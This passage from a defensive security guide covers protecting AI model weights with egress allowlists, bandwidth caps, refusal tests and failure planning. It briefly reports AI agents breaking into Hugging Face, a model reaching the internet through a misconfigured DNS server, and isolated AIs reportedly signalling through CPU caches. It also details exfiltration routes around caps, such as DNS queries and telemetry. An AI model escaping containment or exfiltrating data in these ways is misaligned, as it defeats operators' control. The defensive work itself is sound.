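An entry on the list of allowed destinations can permit more than the operator intended. If the training team may use a cloud provider's storage service, a thief can open an account with the same provider and upload the weights there. The proxy could permit only the company's own storage account, but it can normally read only the site's name on an encrypted connection. To identify the account, it has to decrypt the traffic, so passwords and data pass through it in readable form. A reasonable compromise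 is to decrypt only connections to services where anyone can open an account, such as cloud storage and code-hosting sites.

A rule that permits only downloads still lets a little data out, because every request for a file contains text that the requesting program wrote. The list of permitted sites limits who can receive that text, but a thief may control one of those sites.

### Packages, telemetry and name lookups

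A short list of allowed destinations suits a serving cluster, which runs the same few programs for months. It suits research less well, because researchers try new software every day and much of it is designed for machines with open internet access.

Package downloads are the most visible problem. A training job may install dozens of software libraries when it starts. The operator can keep approved copies on an internal server, called a mirror. But if the mirror contacts the internet to fetch any package a job names, data can leave through it. It is safer to have a machine outside the cluster collect new packages on a schedule and send them in, so that jobs can only read packages already on the mirror. Researchers then have to wait, perhaps a day, for a new library, but this leaves time for somebody to check it for malicious code.

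Almost every machine sends telemetry, meaning measurements and logs, to a monitoring system. According to OpenAI's explanation of its December 2024 outage, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a new telemetry service made every server in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API. With thousands of servers doing this at once, the control plane failed in most of OpenAI's large clusters.

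If the monitoring system belongs to an outside company, a thief can also hide stolen data in the telemetry the cluster is permitted to send there, because a log entry can contain any text. The operator can keep the full logs, which investigators need most after a break-in, inside the cluster and send out only numbers in a fixed format.

Data can also leave through DNS lookups, which are easier to overlook than direct connections. Before a program connects to a website, it sends a query for the site's address to a DNS server. If the cluster's own DNS server doesn't have the answer, the query is forwarded until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. A thief who owns a domain can therefore receive data hidden in the queries, even if the firewall blocks every connection to the thief's machines. Stealing a model this way is slow, since 1 TB would take 77 days at 150 bytes per query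 and 1,000 queries per second, but a single query can carry a password.

The operator can't turn off DNS lookups entirely, because the cluster's own services use them to find each other. In OpenAI's outage, the DNS service depended on the failed control plane. Services kept working on cached answers at first, but more of them failed during the next 20 minutes as those answers expired. A cluster therefore needs a DNS server that resolves internal names and refuses all other queries. Jobs don't need to look up outside names themselves, because the proxy looks up the ones on its list.

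### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided which types of work could safely resume.

The company's technical report on the incident describes the new network rules, some of which it was still putting in place in late August. According to OpenAI:

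- Research clusters may contact only approved outside destinations. The restriction extends to indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links.
- High-risk or untrusted work gets no internet access, direct or indirect. Where it needs web pages, it can use a service that supplies saved copies.
- Other research work may fetch live pages through that service only with approval for the particular case.
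- Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls should stop a hijacked program from changing them or opening a new route.
- On the approved connections, monitoring systems look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

High-risk work also has two independent layers of network isolation, one around its virtual machine and one around the cluster, so a single mistake should not open a connection to the outside. Earlier in August, OpenAI had announced stronger encryption of weights and tighter limits on network and tool access for more capable models.

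OpenAI writes that meeting the new standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much other work was waiting to move to the new environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused part of its development over safety.

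The network rules caused only part of this delay. OpenAI used the same weeks to extend its monitoring and look for evidence that its models behaved as intended. It was also cautious because it suspected that its unreleased Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities. A company that adopts only the outbound rules can expect a shorter delay, though OpenAI's account doesn't show how much shorter.

Even after the August changes, an OpenAI model got online during a training run on September 20 through a badly configured DNS server, and the company paused its most advanced training for another 11 days, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI then announced an "offline world" for training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23. The company saves real web pages and builds a search index for them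 so models can practice searching and browsing without a live connection, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026).

The infrastructure still needs some outside connections for measurements, logs and login checks. An operator with fewer engineers than OpenAI should therefore plan for a few permanent connections and limit how much data can pass through each.

### How long a model takes to leave

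The time needed to steal a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The example model's 1 TB of weights is 8 trillion bits, so copying them out at 100 gigabits per second, the full speed of the cluster's external link, takes 80 seconds. That is too little time for a security team to respond. At 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days.

| Outbound speed | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 250 GB |
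|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 200 Mb/s | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 3.2 Mb/s | 29 days | 7.2 days |

The last column assumes that the thief rounds each weight from 16 bits to four before sending it. Rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate, but a thief would probably accept that, since many companies serve their own models in this form. A VentureBeat comparison of NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin racks gives their speeds for running models at four-bit precision. An operator should therefore plan for the 250 GB copy, which takes a quarter as long to send as the 16-bit copy.

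The cap must be high enough to let customers' answers through. The example cluster produces 100,000 tokens per second, and at four bytes each, the text needs only 3.2 megabits per second. But many services send each token in its own message as soon as it is ready, with an identifier, a timestamp and other labels. If these labels add 250 bytes per token, the same answers need about 200 megabits per second. With a cap that high, the compressed model could leave in under three hours.

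The serving team can avoid this by placing the cap between the engines and the gateway. The engines can then send bare tokens across the slow connection, and the gateway can add the wrappers on the other side. The gateway still needs a fast link to customers, but it holds no weights to steal.

Other traffic also needs bandwidth. If each of the 64 servers sends 1,000 measurements of 16 bytes every 15 seconds, together they use about 0.5 megabits per second. Images need far more bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers under various workloads. A model generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of 700 kilobytes (5.6 megabits) per second, which is more than all the text from the example cluster.

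Suppose the serving team sets the cap at 10 megabits per second and sends bare tokens. Customers' answers use 3.2 of this, so a thief could use the remaining 6.8 without slowing the answers and would need about three and a half days to steal the compressed model. A thief who used more would delay answers, and customers' complaints might expose the theft sooner.

The team can also set the cap by working backward from the time it needs to discover an intruder. If that is 30 days, the cap for a 250 GB model has to be below 0.8 megabits per second. Sending the answers alone takes four times that, so a cap cannot provide 30 days on this cluster unless the team reduces what crosses the boundary. A cap that leaves room for the answers still makes copying the model out take days instead of seconds, which is enough if the alarms work and somebody responds to them.

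A cap also works when nobody can inspect the traffic, because it relies on counting bytes, which takes little effort. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary company networks may be infeasible at AI clusters' data rates. Searching 12.5 gigabytes per second for disguised weights would be very hard.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

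In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic said most of these followed established practice at other companies, but described the bandwidth controls as more experimental.

The controls help security systems detect and block a theft in progress, which can show up as unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic also expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had taken over much of the company's systems would have great difficulty removing a model before somebody noticed. The limits had evidently not reached that point in 2025, and Anthropic's announcement does not include a figure for them.

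Anthropic reports that setting a limit on outbound data also helped its engineers detect and respond to attacks, because they had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. This benefit doesn't depend on the exact limit. Any operator can start with the same inventory of outbound data before buying equipment.

The company also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the bandwidth controls were a step in that direction. According to Constantin, it has since restricted destinations too, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9, 2026.

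### RAND's security levels

Whether a few days' delay is enough depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
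| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber organizations, such as major intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same organizations in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 protections covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers in the first three levels. They did not cover insiders with access to weights, whom the company excluded, or countries that target Anthropic specifically.

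Standards for the higher levels are still being prepared. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a separate standard for level 5. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists preventing the theft of model weights among critical but neglected research areas.

### The SL5 standard's weight enclaves

The standard for level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary version, published in March and written as additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls.

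They propose a network that has no outside connection and contains weight enclaves. Each enclave holds the weights and the systems that must read them, such as those for training and inference. It must be in a single facility and run only approved, signed code. Researchers work in the surrounding network, which also contains less sensitive models. Everything sent there from an enclave passes through a connection with a fixed maximum speed.

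Hardware enforces this maximum. A router setting would belong to the control plane, and an attacker with the right password could raise it. Equipment that physically cannot send faster than 10 megabits per second stays within that limit whatever happens to the software. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the cap therefore limits a theft even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the attempt.

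The cap applies only to outgoing data, but it can also slow the loading of new models and training data into an enclave, because the receiver on an ordinary network connection keeps sending confirmations of what has arrived. If one 64-byte confirmation covers 3,000 bytes of incoming data, an outbound link of 10 megabits per second supports only about 470 megabits per second inbound, and loading 1 TB takes almost five hours. Operators can avoid this by bringing data in on disks or by using a one-way protocol that needs no confirmations.

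The argument holds only if the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary." Where they are not, Thiergart and colleagues write, an operator needs other controls. They do not specify a speed limit, since it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

The example cluster shows how easily the assumption can fail. Its answers amount to about 35 GB of bare text a day, so a week's output is as large as the compressed model. With wrappers, the answers come to more than 2 TB a day, several times the size of the compressed model.

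Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking outputs inside the enclave, for example by having the engine remove the reasoning that customers never see. If that reasoning makes up three quarters of the example's tokens, the rest needs 0.8 megabits per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that tokens compress to about two bytes each, which would halve the rate to 0.4 megabits per second. At that rate, sending out the compressed model would take 58 days, well over the team's 30 days.

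The assumption can also fail when the secret part of a model is small. A company may customize a public model with a 1 GB adapter. A thief can download the public model elsewhere and needs to steal only the adapter, which takes 13 minutes at 10 megabits per second. A thief with enough control over the GPUs might also train a smaller imitation inside the cluster. A four-bit model with 50 billion parameters takes up 25 GB, which the thief could copy out in less than six hours at that rate. The rule that enclaves run only signed code should make such training difficult.

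A company that serves customers over the internet cannot adopt the whole standard, which prohibits outside connections. The standard is mainly meant for a company whose AI does most of its own research, so that its best models are worth more used internally than sold. The example cluster could still use the enclave and the cap. The training and serving teams' machines should be inside the same boundary, because otherwise every new model would have to cross the slow connection to reach the engines.

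### Ways around a cap

**Slow channels.** A cap on the main connection doesn't slow data that leaves through name lookups, telemetry or the administrators' network. A hundred such channels at 100 kilobits per second each would together carry 10 megabits per second. The best defense is to route them all through the same capped connection, so that the total stays fixed however many channels a thief finds. The cap doesn't cover signals that use no network, such as radio emissions from the equipment, so the SL5 standard also requires shielded rooms and racks.

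A thief might stay well below the cap to avoid attention. At 0.3 megabits per second, stealing the compressed model would take 77 days, and by then the company may have released a better one. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to track how many bytes cross the boundary and to look for data hidden in ordinary-looking answers. This tracking may be the only way to detect such a slow theft, because the transfer never reaches the cap.

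If the operator caps the engines' connection but lets the data transfer node send at 100 gigabits per second, a thief who can copy the weights to that node can send them out in 80 seconds. Backups and copies at another site create the same problem. Every place that holds the weights has to be behind a cap, and the caps have to be low enough in total, because a thief can take a different part of the model from each place. A thief who controls two enclaves with 10-megabit-per-second connections can send out 20 megabits per second.

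Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the compressed model out on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The SL5 standard makes carrying data out routine, since anything too large for the capped connection has to travel on encrypted disks. The standard relies on encryption, guarded entrances, background checks and a rule that two cleared people must be present. These measures are expensive, but they force a thief to recruit or deceive someone on the site, which is much riskier than working from another country.

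**Small secrets.** A cap is useful because the weights are large, but many other secrets are tiny. A 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross a 10-megabit-per-second link in 24 milliseconds. Such methods can be extremely valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

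Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithms can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. They identify 44 ways to steal algorithms, many of which involve people rather than networks, and propose five security levels for algorithms that build on the five for weights. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few employees know a complete method. At the upper levels this can mean separate, shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, so it interferes with research more than a bandwidth cap does. They add that a company may reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithms at level 2.

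Encryption keys are another small secret. A thief who has already obtained an encrypted copy of the model from ordinary storage needs only the 32-byte key to read it, and no practical cap on outgoing data can stop 32 bytes. The operator should either keep the encrypted copies behind the cap or hold the key in hardware that never releases it in readable form.

Companies that cannot find enough power in one place may spread a training run over data centers hundreds of kilometers apart. The sites have to exchange gradients, which are about as large as the weights. If the example model needed an exchange every ten seconds, each site would have to send 800 gigabits per second. A cap that allowed this would not protect the weights, because an attacker could copy them out in about ten seconds.

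Some methods need far less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two servers that exchanged results every 500 steps. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, which is still enough for six copies of the model. With the same interval and ten-second steps, each site in the example would send 1 TB about every 83 minutes, so a thief who could use that connection could send the uncompressed model in that time.

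Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied bandwidth limits as a way for outsiders to confirm that a company is not secretly training a large model. In their tests, a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers kept training runs from finishing in a reasonable time but left enough bandwidth for inference. A cap low enough to protect weights would also slow training split across sites.

Thiergart and colleagues accept this conflict. They forbid direct network connections between enclaves and suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange gradients once a day on encrypted disks. At ten seconds per step, sites would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, 17 times as many as in the DiLoCo test. They list as unresolved whether training can work this way and whether any long-distance link can be safe from the most capable governments. The example cluster avoids the conflict because all 512 GPUs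 can sit behind one boundary. A company that must train across several sites currently has to choose between a bandwidth cap that would stop a thief and a connection fast enough for training.

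## Testing the controls and planning for their failure

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if it applies to every route out of the cluster. The surest way to find a forgotten route is to try to send data out without going through the cap. The operator also has to decide in advance what each part of the cluster should do when one of its controls fails.

### Five tests that should end in a refusal

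The operator of the example cluster could run the following tests in order, starting with the functions that would give an attacker the most control:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected refusal | Repeat after updates to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative endpoints | Calls every one without a credential, then with a customer's credential | The proxy returns an error, and the engine's own port doesn't answer | The engine, gateway, proxy, Ray or Kubernetes |
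| Another tenant's machine | Tries an ordinary connection, an RDMA connection and a BMC's address from a training container | No connection opens | Network plugins, drivers, switches or card firmware |
| Expired identity | Presents an expired certificate, an expired user token and a valid certificate for the wrong program | The server rejects all three | The identity system, the proxies or any program that checks tokens |
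| Forbidden outbound connection | Contacts a machine that the company owns outside the cluster, directly, through the proxy and by DNS lookup | Nothing reaches the outside machine | The firewall, proxy or DNS server |
| Limits | Exceeds each limit on requests, tokens, answers per prompt, file sizes and outgoing data | The gateway or engine rejects the excess requests, and the transfer stays below the cap | The engine, gateway or flow-control software |

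All five should also run on a schedule, perhaps monthly, because people change settings between updates.

The endpoint test should run from the internet, from a tenant's container and from the gateway's server, since different checks apply in each place. vLLM's developers list 58 endpoints. Trying five HTTP methods on each from all three places takes 870 calls, which a script can finish in a few minutes. If a control is missing, some of these calls, such as one to `/update_weights`, do damage. The tester should therefore run the full test on a staging copy with the same configuration and try only harmless endpoints, such as `/version`, on the live system.

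Testers should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one. If a request to the storage service fails with the wrong program's certificate, the tester should confirm that the same request succeeds with the right program's certificate. Otherwise the failure may only mean that the service was down or the tester mistyped the address.

To test the cap on outgoing data, the tester can send 1 GB of random bytes to the outside machine. At 10 megabits per second, this takes about 13 minutes. If the file arrives within seconds, the cap does not apply to that route.

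The tester should also check that serious attempts trigger an alarm and that somebody responds. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* describes a live test in which a red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered another agency through an unpatched web server and a phishing attack. The team took over the agency's Windows network, and nobody noticed for five months.

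These tests find wrong settings more reliably than unknown flaws. An ordinary endpoint test would have missed the 2026 flaw that let callers bypass vLLM's API key, because only a specially crafted request exploited it. Once such a flaw is public, the tester can add its request to the script.

### What Cisco tested in Atlanta

Architecture diagrams and product lists document intended designs and purchases, but they are not evidence that a control works. Cisco's case study of its Secure AI Factory, updated on August 31, 2026, illustrates the difference because it records the gaps in Cisco's own design.

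The company built the system in a lab in Atlanta, with two Kubernetes clusters on ten servers. The clusters have 16 GPUs and run five models. One cluster answers questions using a company's documents, and the other runs AI Defense, Cisco's product for inspecting prompts and answers.

The design has five nested boundaries: the edge of the company's network, the perimeter of the AI system, each cluster, each namespace (a section of a cluster with its own rules) and each program. Cisco writes that a hijacked program would have to cross all five to send data to the internet, but only the inner three are in place. The firewall for the outer edge is in the rack, but nobody has configured it, and Cisco is using a temporary bypass.

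Cisco ran six test cases on AI Defense:

| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| Single-message attacks on a model before release | Passed |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Not available in this type of deployment |
| Prompt injection, through the inspection interface | Passed |
| Sensitive data, through the inspection interface | Caught a US Social Security number but missed a credential |
| Prompt injection and a Social Security number, through the gateway | Passed |
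| An unsafe answer, through the gateway | Passed |

The passes show that the inspection works on the paths Cisco tried. They are too few to give a detection rate, because most of the cases list only two or three results. Passing the first case meant only that the attack tool finished running and produced a risk report, so that pass doesn't show that the model resisted the attacks.

The missed credential was a password and text formatted like an OpenAI API key. Cisco confirmed that the policy was active and inspected both prompts and answers. The policy missed the credential because its active detectors looked for personal data, such as Social Security numbers, and none looked for secrets. Cisco's remedy is to add a credential detector and repeat the test.

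The original test plan also had a working AI Defense API key written directly into its instructions. Cisco notes that the lab has to replace the key. Test scripts need the same protection as production settings because they list every sensitive address in the cluster and testers share them widely.

### What Cisco has not yet proved

Cisco did not test whether its rules block forbidden connections between programs. Each namespace starts with a policy that permits no connections, and administrators then add the ones that programs need. Cisco has defined two tests of these rules but has not recorded evidence from either. In one, a program in a new namespace tries to reach a model, and in the other, a hijacked program tries to move laterally.

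A small mistake could make such a policy useless. Cisco's basic policy contains an empty rule, which permits nothing in Cisco's network software, Cilium, but permits everything in Kubernetes' own policy format. An administrator who copied the rule into the Kubernetes format would open the namespace, and the file would look almost the same.

Network diagrams can mislead in a similar way. Cisco puts the two clusters on separate networks, but both networks share a routing table. The separation therefore doesn't by itself stop one cluster from reaching the other, and only a connection attempt would show whether another rule blocks it.

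For a customer, the most important missing test is an independent capture of outgoing traffic. Cisco writes that prompts and answers never leave the customer's company, because AI Defense inspects them locally and exchanges only policies and event records with Cisco's cloud. The test cases confirm that the local inspection works, but they don't show whether anything else leaves.

To test whether prompts leak out, an operator could have a switch outside both clusters copy every outgoing packet to a recorder that the AI software doesn't control. The tester would then send 1 GB of random text as prompts and check where the outgoing packets went. The recorder couldn't read the encrypted packets, but it could count their bytes. If only a few megabytes went out, most of the text must have stayed inside, though some prompts could still have leaked.

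The monitoring has gaps too. One cluster sends 130,000 to 160,000 security events a day to the log system, but the other sends none because the log system lacked the capacity. Eight of the eleven detection rules have produced events. The other three may detect rare attacks or may not work, so a tester should trigger each of the three deliberately. Cisco also warns that searches from an account without permission to read the right logs return no results and no error, which looks the same as a day with no events.

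Cisco also did not test the system by deliberately breaking parts of it (fault injection), such as by switching off a server or unplugging a cable. It therefore describes the system as designed for high availability, but not verified to achieve it.

### Drift and forgotten exceptions

A cluster that passes every test can still become less secure as people change it. An engineer might open a port to fix an urgent problem, for example, and forget to close it. This gradual divergence between approved and actual settings is called configuration drift.

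Software can compare the two sets of settings automatically. When Cisco checked its Atlanta network, the controller reported that all six switches matched their intended configuration. Such a report doesn't show that the intended configuration is safe. If somebody has added a bypass to the approved settings, the switches will still match them, so an operator needs both the comparison and the refusal tests.

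Approved exceptions accumulate unless somebody removes them. If the example cluster's administrators grant one exception a week and never withdraw any, 52 will be open after a year, compared with about four if each expires after 30 days. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date that software enforces. Administrators should track long-lived credentials alongside these exceptions. Cisco's log collector uses two such credentials, and the company has no written procedure for replacing them.

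Two exceptions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one lets training servers send files to an internal package mirror, and another lets the mirror connect to any website. A thief could then copy checkpoints to the mirror and from there to the internet. Someone reviewing each request separately could miss this route, but testers would find it by trying to send a test file from a training server through the mirror to an outside website.

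### Static stability and fresh decisions

Some failures remove a control altogether, for example when the system that issues credentials or network rules goes down. AWS designs its services for static stability, meaning the data plane keeps working from its last known state when the control plane fails.

*Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, tolerates control plane failures. Each physical server keeps a local copy of everything it needs to route its virtual servers' traffic. If the control plane fails, customers may be unable to launch new virtual servers, but existing ones keep running and communicating.

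Starting replacements is a control plane task, so a statically stable service also needs spare capacity that is already running. Amazon spreads such a service over three separate sites and runs each at about 66% of its tested load, so that any two can carry all the work. If the example's serving team needs 256 GPUs for its normal load and follows this pattern, it must run 384, all with the model loaded. The extra 128 GPUs are expensive, but local copies of rules and credentials cost almost nothing.

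Static stability has a security drawback. During an outage, a server may not receive a new firewall rule, but traffic allowed by the old rules keeps flowing. An administrator who discovers a hijacked serving engine during the outage can't isolate it by changing the rules, and may have to switch off its server through the BMC.

Zero trust, by contrast, requires fresh access decisions, which are impossible while the decision point is down. AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal shift* describes control planes as optimized for consistent data and data planes as optimized for availability. Fresh decisions need consistent data, so they make ordinary traffic depend on the control plane, which is less available.

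The usual compromise is to let a decision stay valid for a limited time. For example, a program can use a certificate until it expires without contacting the issuer.

### When the certificate issuer fails

Suppose the example cluster's programs have one-hour certificates and renew them every 30 minutes. When the issuer fails, every certificate is at most 30 minutes old, so each has between 30 and 60 minutes left. Nothing breaks for the first half hour. Certificates then start to expire, and after an hour no program can open an authenticated connection.

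Requests fail sooner than these figures suggest, because each one needs several valid certificates. If the programs' renewal times are evenly spread, half of the certificates have expired after 45 minutes. A call between two programs needs both certificates to be valid, so only a quarter of pairs still work. A request that passes through a gateway, an engine and a storage server needs three valid certificates, so only one in eight combinations still works. Connections already open may last longer, depending on how often the operator closes them.

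| Certificate lifetime | Renewal after | New calls stop, counted from the start of the outage | A stolen key works for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 7 days |

Credentials with longer lifetimes keep working through longer issuer outages, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen one. Renewing credentials earlier leaves programs some extra time when an outage begins, without extending how long a stolen credential works. If the cluster's 640 registered programs renewed every ten minutes, the issuer would handle about one request per second, which is still a light load. A second issuer that can take over from the first helps more, unless the same fault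 stops both.

The harm from giving a thief more time depends on what the stolen identity allows. A thief inside the cluster with the serving engine's identity could read the 1 TB of weights from storage within minutes, so even one hour is too long. If the identity instead gives access to customers' requests in the logs, the thief gets new data for as long as the key works, so a day is much worse than an hour.

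An alarm at the first failed renewal gives the team at least 30 minutes to repair the issuer, if someone is awake to respond. A company without night staff could give 24-hour certificates to programs that handle neither weights nor customer data, and keep one-hour certificates for the rest. Programs with one-hour certificates would still fail if the issuer broke overnight, so a company that promises uninterrupted service needs someone on call.

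### Failing open or closed

When an enforcement point can't reach the decision point, it can either fail open and allow requests or fail closed and refuse them. An attacker may be able to cause the outage. For example, if the outbound firewall fails open, a thief who can overload it can also remove the limit on how much stolen data can leave. Controls that protect secrets should therefore fail closed, but failing closed would be needlessly disruptive elsewhere.

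| Function | What should happen while the decision point is down |
|---|---|
| Prompts from customers with valid tokens | Continue for a limited time under the last known rules |
| Token limits that several gateways share | Each gateway enforces an equal part of the limit |
| Training jobs that are already running | Continue |
| New training jobs | Wait |
| Saving checkpoints | Allow new files, but no reading or overwriting |
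| Reading weights or checkpoints | Refuse |
| New outbound connections | Refuse |
| Administrative commands | Refuse, except from an emergency account |

If inference continues when a control fails, the most likely harm is that a customer whose access the company has just withdrawn can send prompts a little longer. Refusing requests would cut off every customer. If rate limits are split evenly across four gateways, a tenant limited to 20,000 tokens per second would get 5,000 at each.

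A running training job has already passed its checks. Stopping one that uses 256 GPUs would waste about $770 to $1,020 an hour, at the A100 rental price of $3 to $4 per GPU-hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz give. The job also needs to save its progress, or a hardware failure during the outage could destroy days of work. If it can add new checkpoints but not read old ones, it can save its progress without letting a thief copy checkpoints through that access.

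Weight access should fail closed because the company can't undo a theft. Engines that have already loaded the model keep serving, but an engine that crashes can't reload it, so capacity shrinks as the outage continues. Static stability requires spare engines, which delay this problem.

A product's defaults may not suit the cluster. llm-d's standard setup, for example, fails open. The operator should switch off each decision point in the staging copy and watch what happens.

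### Emergency access

An organization needs an account, often called a break-glass account, for repairing the identity system when nobody can log in through it. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends creating this account in advance, with its permissions attached and its password and keys set, then locking the credentials in a physical or virtual vault.

AWS warns against creating the emergency account only when an emergency begins, and against creating it in advance but attaching its powerful permissions only when needed. Both designs look safer, but they require changes through the control plane, which may have failed. Users can still log in to existing AWS accounts during such a failure, because authentication belongs to the data plane.

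A virtual vault causes the same problem if people open it with the company's ordinary login. The example cluster's administrators could keep the credentials on two hardware keys in separate safes. They could store the addresses of the BMCs and the certificate issuer on paper, since DNS may also be down. The management network must accept these credentials without contacting the failed system.

Such an account conflicts with the advice that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. The operator can reduce the risk by requiring two people to open the safes, sending an alarm over a separate channel whenever anyone logs in, and replacing the credentials after each use. The account should be able to restart the issuer and restore network rules, but not read model weights, so that someone who tricks the company into declaring an emergency gains less.

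The team should practice with the account at least twice a year. An expired key, or a safe whose combination only a former employee knows, is much easier to replace before an outage.

### What security audits cover

Customers and regulators often ask for an audit against a recognized standard instead of the results of such tests. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of the main standards, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit framework, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The foundation found that many of the controls still apply to AI data centers, but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

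An operator can add its own checks where the standards fall short:

| Gap in the standards | What an operator can add |
|---|---|
| GPU fabrics lack the inspection points that the standards assume | RDMA connection attempts between tenants |
| One hijacked management system can affect the whole cluster | Attempts to reach BMCs and management software from every other network |
| Checkpoints get too little protection | Attempts to read and overwrite a checkpoint with the wrong identity |
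| No common terms exist for weight theft, altered checkpoints or sabotaged training | A written and rehearsed response to each |
| Few standards outside classified settings deal adequately with signals that leak from equipment | Shielding, if intelligence agencies are a likely threat |

The foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where a GPU cluster needs substitutes for them. It also notes that the cost of lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an attack. The example's operator should decide in advance who may stop a training run at night, because the person on duty may otherwise hesitate while a thief copies the model.

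The analysis covers single-owner, single-tenant data centers that train models. The example cluster also has a second tenant and serves customers, so an audit could miss more there.

Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits also rely on snapshots of a system. If the serving team updates its engine every two weeks, 26 versions may run between two annual audits, and the auditor may see only one. Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuous monitoring and compliance checks instead. Running the refusal tests automatically after each update would provide part of this, and an auditor could review the saved results.

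### Whether zero trust reduces breaches

There is little measured evidence that organizations suffer fewer breaches after adopting zero trust. In *Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks*, Menard, Reyes and Bateman (2025) linked attack techniques to known countermeasures, and those countermeasures to zero-trust principles. They then tested whether techniques with zero-trust countermeasures appeared less often in 9,477 recorded incidents.

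Among moderately common attack techniques, those that an organization can counter by hardening its systems appeared about 26% less often, and those it can counter by isolating parts of its network about 16% less often. Neither effect was statistically significant among rarer techniques. Countermeasures that detect attackers made no significant difference in either group.

This is weak evidence about zero trust. The database contains only organizations that reported incidents and does not record which of them had adopted zero trust, so Menard and colleagues had to infer adoption from the attacks that succeeded. They also left out the 62 most common techniques, each of which appeared in more than 7,100 incidents, because there were too few of them to analyze as a group.

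Insurance claims give more direct evidence about letting remote users into the internal network through a virtual private network (VPN), a practice that zero trust is meant to replace. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* cites figures from the insurer At-Bay showing that, among ransomware attacks with a known entry point, the share that began with a VPN rose from 38% in 2023 to 73% in 2025. An earlier At-Bay release, reproduced in windpress.info's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware*, found that companies running their own VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud VPN or none.

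The comparison doesn't prove that VPNs caused the difference, because companies that run their own may also have older systems or fewer security staff. Removing a VPN also leaves attackers with other ways in. According to At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), 52% of all claims began with an email.

The US military has tested zero-trust systems with simulated attacks. Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud-based office system, met all 91 of the Pentagon's basic zero-trust requirements and 60 of 61 advanced ones, according to PEO Digital, a Navy technology office. NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering center, lists Microsoft, whose software Flank Speed runs on, among the test's participants. Such a test is stronger evidence than a product list, but it doesn't measure how many breaches the system prevents.

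After 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) concluded in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* that even partial zero trust could help if well-trained defenders supported it. That condition makes it hard to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the defenders.

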